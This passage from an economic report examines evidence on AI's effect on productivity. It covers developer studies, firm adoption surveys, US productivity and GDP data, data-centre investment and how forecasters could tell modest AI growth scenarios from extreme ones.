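The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because developers chose when to adopt AI. In a simple comparison, the average effect of adoption is about 42 percent. With two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, the effect falls to between 14 and 18 percent and is no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

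Developers who know their company is counting pull requests can also split their work into smaller pieces. That does not seem to have happened here. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers added new features and bug fixes at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures how useful the extra code was.

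The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, partly because it had more developers, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It closed most of the gap with AI tools that review code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not show slower damage, such as code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

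He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and much of its code was new. In code repositories started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent. In older ones, the gain was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer in April 2026. That is only about $19 per pull request, so the tool's cost probably did not limit the gains.

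A literature review by He and colleagues shows that earlier studies of programmers disagree. In several experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, but experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19 percent slower with it. Engineers at Microsoft produced about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The results may differ partly because short studies capture only the initial gain, and partly because the code differed in age.

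### From writing code to shipping it

A company earns nothing from code until someone uses it, so *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures more than the amount of code people write. It combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. In a matched event study, researchers pair people who start using a tool with similar people and compare how the two groups' output changes around the start date.

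Demirer and colleagues studied three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines of code, raised the number of commits (saved changes to a program) by 40 percent. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work interactively with the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

The 180 percent gain in commits came with only 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install). Santo (2026), in *real artists still ship*, a blog post that quotes these results, describes a programmer's experience of coding faster than ever without shipping more than before. Quartz (2026) reports an even larger gap between code written and software released for conversational assistants, with 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more code submitted for review and 20 percent more releases.

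Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to weak links, as in the growth models where scarce human tasks limit output. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and approve its release. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is only 0.25.

The output of the insurer in the earlier example depends equally on paperwork and site visits. With an elasticity of 0.25, 180 percent more paperwork would raise that output by about 24 percent, and unlimited paperwork would raise it by only 26 percent.

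An estimate of 0.25 supports the view of economists who expect bottlenecks to hold growth down. It is close to the values of 0.2 and 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, and well below the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for AI research. But it comes from a single industry over only a few years. Firms can reorganise work around a bottleneck if they have time, as the company with the doubling target did when it handed much of its code review to AI. Over a decade, AI might therefore replace human effort more easily than this estimate implies. Demirer makes a similar point in an MIT Sloan article, where the researchers conclude that the effect of AI tools depends on whether they relieve the later stages of a process or only speed up one stage.

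Even the increase in releases may overstate the benefit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Value may still have risen, since people have limited time for apps and may get more out of a better one in the same time. But the lack of increased usage makes it unlikely that the amount of useful software grew by 30 percent, as releases did.

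Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI increased software output by 30 percent and each unit kept its value, that would raise GDP once, by about 0.6 percent. For AI to have a larger effect, people in other industries would have to use it too.

### How many firms use AI, and how intensively

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Eighteen percent said yes in the survey result that Korinek and colleagues used for their simulations. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) report that the share has been rising and is generally higher among larger firms.

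A firm counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help with an email or the whole company has rebuilt its work around AI. Surveys of workers give a better idea of intensity. In estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that the Swedish business site Realtid reports in *AI ökar tempot*, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. They used it in just under 6 percent of all working hours. (The share of workers can exceed the share of firms because large firms employ more people, and because employees can use AI without their employer having adopted it.)

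A rough calculation shows what this much use could have done. Suppose that AI saves 27 percent of the labour in those hours, the average that Acemoglu took from experiments, and that workers put all the time they save into more output. With labour at about 60 percent of costs, the gain is

0.06 × 0.27 × 0.6 ≈ 1 percent

AI's estimated contribution to productivity growth comes to about a third of a percentage point a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Realtid gives a similar range of 0.25 to 0.5 points. The real gain could easily be smaller, because some people use the time they save to take breaks or polish work that was already good enough.

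Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives say AI has made their firms more productive and expect larger gains, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive. According to a Czech summary of the survey, Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, the largest gains were more than 2 percent, in finance and highly skilled services. Firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 cited outdated technology, a lack of skilled staff, worries about data misuse and doubts about what AI can do.

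Most of these firms rent AI instead of building it. According to a second summary, Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, capital deepening (more equipment for each worker) accounts for only about 15 percent of the short-run productivity gains that the surveyed firms attribute to AI. In the 1990s, it accounted for much of the gain from computers. A firm that uses AI today often pays for a subscription, which it books as an ordinary expense, while a few technology companies own the data centres. The spending boom and the productivity gains therefore occur largely in different firms, and economists have to measure them separately.

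### US labour productivity since 2019

The most recent productivity figures look encouraging. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output rose at a rate of 3.7 percent while hours worked hardly changed. Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Polish newspaper Parkiet gives the agency's newly revised figures for the two previous years in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

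| Period | Growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019, per year | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, per year | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% |

An annual rate of 3.6 percent means that productivity rose by about 0.9 percent in three months and would rise by 3.6 percent over a year at that pace, though the pace often doesn't last. The agency first reported the previous quarter's annual rate as 1.4 percent and later revised it to 2.1 percent.

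The comparison with 2007–2019 is more meaningful because it covers several years. Productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019, about as much as Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add. But the timing fits AI poorly, because almost half of the period had passed before ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth was also fastest in 2024 and slowed in 2025 and 2026, as more people started using AI. If AI were the main cause, growth should have risen over those years, unless something else was slowing it.

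The years from 2007 to 2019 were also unusually weak, since they include the financial crisis and the slow recovery. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) puts the long-run average at about 2 percent, so growth of 2.2 percent is close to normal.

Total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the effect of extra equipment, would measure AI's influence better, but it takes longer to calculate. The 2025 results in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* came out only in November 2026, so TFP data don't yet cover the most recent AI agents.

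Even with better timing, statisticians may count a gain from AI as capital deepening when it belongs in TFP, or the other way round, as Soto and colleagues explain. Statisticians also infer the output of many services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, halves its prices and sells as many contracts as before, its revenue falls. Its measured output falls too, unless the price index captures the full price cut.

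The same release showed workers receiving 53.0 percent of the sector's output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. In simulations by Korinek and colleagues, this share falls as AI replaces workers. But the decline is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, because many other things affect how firms divide their income between workers and owners.

### What building data centres adds to GDP

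Building data centres counts towards GDP, so AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it. This increase doesn't show whether AI makes people more productive, since building data centres that turned out to be useless would raise GDP just as much for a while.

To measure the effect, economists have to subtract imports. GDP covers only what a country produces, but its statisticians record investment at the full price of what companies buy:

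GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $60 million pays for imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million, the part that American builders, electricians and suppliers produced.

Failing to deduct imported equipment can make AI look like the only source of economic growth. Jason Furman of Harvard University estimated that spending on data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but Mint notes that estimates of this kind do not deduct imported equipment. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related investment contributed about half a percentage point of the economy's 2.2 percent growth in 2025, or less than a quarter of the total.

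Soto and colleagues add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment to growth in each quarter, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. They find a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, mostly from software and computers. The subtraction cancelled much of that contribution in quarters when imports jumped.

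Their estimate is approximate because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. The category for computers includes ordinary office machines, and spending on power facilities includes equipment for factories unrelated to AI. The investment budgets of the large technology companies, which journalists often quote, also include spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, because it also owns a huge network of warehouses.

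*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper from November, reports that demand from data centres has driven up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. These increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Part of the boom in dollar spending therefore reflects higher prices, which real GDP growth excludes.

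The spending effect is also temporary, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If spending on data centres goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it adds at most one percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 2 percent, it adds almost nothing the next year, even though companies are building as much as before. Lasting growth has to come from what people do with the data centres.

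### Has AI already raised productivity?

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on total US productivity "appear to be small so far". They attribute the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find small and mixed effects on the labour market, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations.

In the staff paper, Carollo and colleagues think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the transition is still ahead. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so the paper covers little of the second half of the year.

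According to Mint, research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment boom. Tighter immigration policy may also help explain higher productivity. It removed workers from farming, construction and other sectors with relatively low output per hour, which raises the average even if the remaining workers produce no more. Keynes, in a Financial Times column republished as *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, adds that uncertainty about tariffs may have made companies reluctant to hire.

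Keynes nevertheless sees early signs of AI in the data for individual industries. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asked workers how much time AI saved them. They then compared each industry's productivity growth since the release of ChatGPT with its growth between 2015 and 2019. The industries whose workers reported saving the most time, such as information services and professional services, also had unusually fast productivity growth. The link became slightly stronger when Keynes added data for the third quarter of 2025.

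This is a better test than looking at the national average, because a tariff or a recession that affects all industries equally cannot produce the pattern. Comparing each industry with its own past also removes some long-standing differences between industries. But industries that were about to speed up for other reasons may also have been the quickest to adopt AI. Online services, for example, changed a lot during the pandemic, which falls between the two periods in the comparison.

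Soto and colleagues find less evidence of an effect when they divide the economy into industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, but it was already doing so, and the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly constant. They would take a widening gap between the high and low exposure groups as early evidence of an effect. The groups are broad and could hide gains in a few industries.

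Estimates of AI's effects can also depend on when researchers assume AI became widespread. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis find in their main model that AI raises productivity and lets firms use fewer inputs. The results are less robust under a different assumption about that date.

In a study Keynes describes, Jonathan Haskel and others treat 2017 as the turning point because a paper published that year introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar models. They compare 2017–2024 with 2012–2017. If their broad definition of AI is right, some of the productivity growth before ChatGPT could also be due to AI, so it would not contradict an explanation based on technology. But it would still not be evidence that chatbots and agents have had much effect.

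Economists who call the effect of AI small and those who see early signs of it in a few industries could both be right. An effect of a quarter to half a percentage point a year, as in the estimate reported in Realtid, would be valuable, but productivity growth ordinarily varies by more than that from one year to the next.

Productivity gains from new technology have come late before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom from computers arrived in the mid-1990s. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed suggest that the United States may again be in the early stages of a boom that will be clear only in hindsight. They see few signs so far of the thorough reorganisation that firms needed before earlier technologies raised productivity.

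### How much of AI research is automated

Faster AI research matters more for long-run growth than the same gain elsewhere, because better AI can speed up the next round of research. Most of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work under light supervision in August 2026, but it has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

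These two findings are compatible if the remaining work limits the pace. In the CES formula, making 26 percent of research tasks free would make research about 2.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.61. It would be only about 1.5 times as fast with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate for software. Both figures assume that researchers immediately move to other tasks and that supervising the AI takes no time. They also leave out the chips needed for experiments, so the actual speed-up should be smaller.

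Evidence from outside the companies is scarcer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The share of pull requests with detectable traces of AI rose from zero in early 2024 to 17 percent by the end of the study. The true share is probably higher, since programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. The company that tried to double its output labelled its own AI-written pull requests, which made up about 90 percent of its total by April 2026.

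People in these organisations have kept reviewing about 80 percent of the pull requests that show no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits. Reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. As in ordinary software companies, people seem to be examining each piece of work less closely, which reduces how much review slows research but could let more mistakes through.

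AI is still improving quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year, or twice as efficient about every seven and a half months. They add that progress is accelerating by some measures. Any acceleration isn't enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development, because companies have also been adding researchers and chips.

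In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that better AI was not yet speeding up research enough for the feedback to sustain itself. Their judgement depends on engineers' reports of their own speed, which are not reliable. Developers liked the early autocomplete tools even in studies that found little or no measurable effect, as He and colleagues point out. If AI engineers overestimate their gains in the same way, the feedback is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

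## What early effects can tell a forecaster

The small effects of AI measured so far could be early signs of either a modest boost to growth or something much larger. In the simulations by Korinek and colleagues, the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios have the same affected share and diffusion in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### Three paths with the same beginning

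Korinek and colleagues assume that the affected share and diffusion follow logistic curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near a ceiling. The ceiling for the affected share is all cognitive work, or 62 percent of all work, and the ceiling for diffusion is 100 percent. The curves give values for the years between mid-2026 and 2030, and the short formula for total factor productivity (TFP) turns these into approximate gains.

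| Date | Share of all work done with AI (modest / substantial / extreme) | TFP above the no-AI path (modest / substantial / extreme) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% / 1.4% / 1.4% | 0.3% / 0.3% / 0.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% / 2.0% / 2.6% | 0.3% / 0.4% / 0.8% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% / 3.9% / 7.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% / 2.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% / 7.1% / 17% | 0.5% / 1.8% / 7.1% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% / 12% / 30% | 0.7% / 3.2% / 14.4% |

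At the start of 2027, the extreme scenario is only half a percentage point ahead of the modest one. The gap grows to 2.3 points by the start of 2028 and almost 14 points by 2030.

### How far small effects should move a forecast

What matters to a forecaster is how probable the evidence would be under each scenario. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one scenario is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Evidence with a ratio near one should barely change a forecaster's estimate of how likely each scenario is.

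Suppose a forecaster considers only two scenarios and gives the extreme one a 20 percent chance and the modest one 80 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that small productivity effects in late 2026 had a 90 percent chance of occurring in the extreme scenario and a 95 percent chance in the modest one. The new odds are

0.25 × (0.90 / 0.95) ≈ 0.237

Small early effects should lead a forecaster who gave the extreme scenario a 20 percent chance to lower it to about 19 percent. If the effects were still just as small at the start of 2029, the probability of seeing such small effects might be 5 percent in the extreme scenario and 95 percent in the modest one. The forecaster should then lower the chance of the extreme scenario to 1.3 percent.

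These probabilities are invented, but the contrast between the two dates follows from the scenarios. Small effects in 2026 count against anyone who predicted large ones by now. In the standard simulation in *GATE*, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Ordinary growth that year would be strong evidence against the simulation's dates, but much weaker evidence against the model's claim that growth takes off once AI can do most tasks.

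### How long a modest boost could stay hidden

Productivity data are also noisy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The Tribune (2026) reports that output had grown faster than the agency first estimated. The revision of 0.7 points was more than twice the Dallas Fed article's boost of 0.3 points. Since these are annual rates, the revision raised the level of productivity by less than 0.2 percent, but that is still more than half of what the boost would add in a year.

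Early figures can fail to show a turning point. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, recalls that the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup in US productivity growth. Later revisions showed that the pickup had begun before 1995.

Even perfectly measured growth varies from year to year. Suppose that yearly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points around a known trend, and that each year is independent of the others. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5 / √n. A simple one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects a boost if average growth is more than 1.645 standard errors above the trend. For a true boost of 0.3 points to have an even chance of passing, the test needs

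n = (1.645 × 1.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 68 years

The answer depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points. If it were 1 point, the answer would be about 30 years. The table uses 1.5 points throughout, including for GDP growth, and rounds up to whole years.

| Extra growth a year | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points (Dallas Fed article) | 68 | 155 |
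| 0.7 points (Aghion and Bunel's estimate from tasks) | 13 | 29 |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs baseline) | 3 | 7 |
| 3.4 points (substantial scenario, last year) | 1 | 2 |
| 13.4 points (extreme scenario, last year) | 1 | 1 |

The Dallas Fed's boost lasts only ten years, so nobody could collect 68 years of data on it. With ten years of data, the test would find no boost 84 percent of the time if the boost were real, and 95 percent of the time if it were not. A decade without a clear rise in productivity growth would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not added 0.3 points a year.

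A jump to 15 percent growth would be obvious, because it is almost nine standard deviations above the trend. Growth of 5 percent would also pass the test in a single year, but it would be harder to interpret, since an economy recovering from a recession can grow that fast without new technology. According to Axios, Anthropic's economists similarly warn that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals.

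### Why early data can understate a technology

Noise can hide an effect in either direction, but there is also reason to expect early productivity figures to be too low. Firms that adopt a major new technology have to invest in redesigning their work and training their staff, and national statistics mostly don't count this investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

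A hypothetical firm with 100 workers produces 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to reorganise the business around AI, so output falls to 95 while hours stay the same. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although the five workers are building something valuable. When they finish and return to their old jobs, the firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by almost 16 percent from its low point, which overstates the true gain of 10 percent.

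If one worker in 200 across an economy were doing this kind of work, measured productivity would be about 0.5 percent lower, enough to hide more than a year and a half of the Dallas Fed's boost.

Electricity is the usual example of a long delay. Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, says it took nearly 100 years to get from the first electric currents to faster productivity growth. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry worked out the principles between the 1820s and 1840s, and commercial electric lighting arrived in 1879. In the 1900s, factories began to give each machine its own motor. Until then, one large engine had driven all the machines through shafts and belts, so managers had to place machines near the shafts. With separate motors, they could arrange them in the order of the work. Strong productivity growth came only in the 1920s.

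The delay this implies for AI depends on where the comparison starts. Daly dates the foundations of AI to the 1930s to 1950s, so a delay of about 90 years would end between the 2020s and the 2040s. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 is more like the first commercial lighting, a delay similar to the one that followed lighting would put the gains in the 2060s. If it is more like the unit drive, they would come in the early 2040s. Electricity's history shows that a long delay is possible, but one example with several plausible starting points is not enough to predict when the gains from AI will come.

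The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that never pays off, since productivity is weak early on in both cases. To use the curve as evidence, a forecaster has to find firms that are reorganising. Daly describes banks that use AI to check loan documents but leave the rest of the process unchanged, and compares this to replacing a steam engine with an electric motor without changing the factory floor. She thinks generative AI may be useful without being the innovation that leads firms to reorganise.

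A long delay wouldn't be evidence for a takeoff over a modest boost. Electricity took a long time to raise productivity growth in Europe, and then raised it only temporarily, by a little over one percentage point a year. If AI follows the same path, its boost to growth will also be late and modest.

### Detecting a software explosion

An explosion in AI software might be visible before it affected GDP, but even there an observer would need time to recognise it. Li and colleagues calculate how much time in a model where improvements arrive at random intervals and each one makes the software better by the same percentage. The observer has to choose between two explanations:

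- **Steady progress.** Improvements keep arriving at the same average rate.
- **Accelerating progress.** Each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner on average.

Suppose each improvement makes software 10 percent more efficient, and the feedback is as strong as in the 17-month example (λ − β = 0.39). Each improvement then speeds up the arrival of the next by a factor of

1.1^0.39 ≈ 1.038

or just under 4 percent. Random waiting times vary by far more than that, so the first few improvements reveal almost nothing. The evidence builds up faster later on, because the gap between the two explanations widens with every improvement.

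If the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of error in each direction, the approximate number of improvements needed is

n ≈ (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) / (ln 1.038)^(2/3) ≈ 29

The exact minimum is 30. By then, software is about 17 times as efficient as at the start, and improvements are arriving three times as fast. Reaching that point takes 11.4 months on average, which leaves 5.6 months before the model reaches infinity.

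Progress in smaller steps is easier to assess, because it gives the observer more data.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until detection | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

These are the best possible results for someone who has only the record of improvements. They assume that the observer sees every improvement and its exact date, and knows the initial rate of progress and how strong any acceleration would be. They also assume that the acceleration starts at the beginning of the record and that the observer makes a single decision at the end. Checking for an explosion after every improvement would produce more false alarms, so the 5 percent error rate would no longer hold.

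Real observers know much less. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10 percent case, that is nearly 50, which would leave only about three months. If the observer also has no idea how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because very weak acceleration looks just like steady progress. In the earlier near-threshold example, where λ − β was only 0.05, the formula gives about 113 improvements of 10 percent each, which would take around four and a half years to observe.

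It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI system, and it withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this case to show that the number of results a system produces differs from the number that people have checked and can build on. However, a real observer may have information that the model leaves out, such as what a company's researchers say about their own work.

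### What to watch before GDP

In the mid-1990s, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan distrusted the official productivity figures because companies were investing so heavily in information technology. As Daly recounts, he looked at detailed data and talked to executives instead. Shops and wholesalers were using software to hold less stock, and trucking companies were using GPS to make fewer empty trips. He concluded that productivity was about to grow faster, and he was right. This is a single case that people remember because it worked out, and other things helped the economy in those years, including deregulation and stable energy prices. But it shows how detailed evidence can reveal a change before the national totals do.

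For AI, the inputs of the Anthropic model are good candidates. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, diffusion and productivity gains are increasing. The table compares recent estimates with the values each scenario implies for the start of 2028.

| Measure | Recent estimate | Modest, 2028 | Substantial, 2028 | Extreme, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (work AI can do or help with) | 14% | 16% | 20% | 29% |
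| Diffusion (how much of that work people use AI for) | 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Productivity gain on each piece of work | 35–57% | 35% | 48% | 82% |
| Automated share of AI use | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

If the share of tasks affected by AI rises by one or two percentage points a year, that favours the modest scenario. A rise of about four points a year favours the substantial scenario, and a rise of about ten favours the extreme one. The yearly change is more informative than the level, because the level depends on how researchers count. The estimate of 14 percent gives half weight to tasks where Claude only assists a person and no weight to tasks where people rarely use it. A different counting rule could easily change the estimate by more than the four points that separate the modest and substantial scenarios in 2028.

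**Diffusion.** Measures of diffusion also depend heavily on whether a survey counts firms or people. The 18 percent of US firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. A consistent survey could still be very informative. If its error had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a result of 25 percent in early 2028 would be about 11 times as likely in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The forecaster who started with a 20 percent chance of the extreme scenario should then raise it to about 74 percent. A result near 14 percent would favour the modest scenario, although political opposition could also slow diffusion even if AI is useful.

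**Gain per task.** Gains that stay near 35 percent would support the modest scenario, and gains above 80 percent the extreme one. The choice of method matters even more here, because trials and leading firms give estimates of 35 to 57 percent, while an estimate from conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people about five times as productive. Forecasters should therefore compare new trials with earlier ones of the same kind, and prefer trials that measure finished products, since in software the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing it.

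About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, where a person hands over the whole task. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share is about three quarters. An automation share that stays near half would favour the modest scenario, and one near 90 percent would favour the extreme scenario. But the share is a better guide to who gains than to how productive AI is, because a given cost saving raises TFP by about the same amount whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. Korinek and colleagues tested a case with high automation, moderate gains per task and scarce capital. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

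**Pace of AI research.** The table has no value for this measure because the Anthropic model does not include any effect of AI on its own development. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index currently makes AI research about 9 percent more productive, and that acceleration would become self-sustaining above 15 percent. Using that threshold as a rough guide, a figure that stays near 9 percent would favour the modest or substantial scenario, while one that stays above 15 percent would make the extreme scenario, and a takeoff after 2030, considerably more likely.

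Activity inside AI companies is a poor substitute for this figure. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day its human researchers worked. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio does not measure how much useful research the agents do, and that the company was also adding computing power. A company could run a better test by repeating the same research project with successive AI models, using the same staff and number of chips each time, and publishing how long each attempt took.
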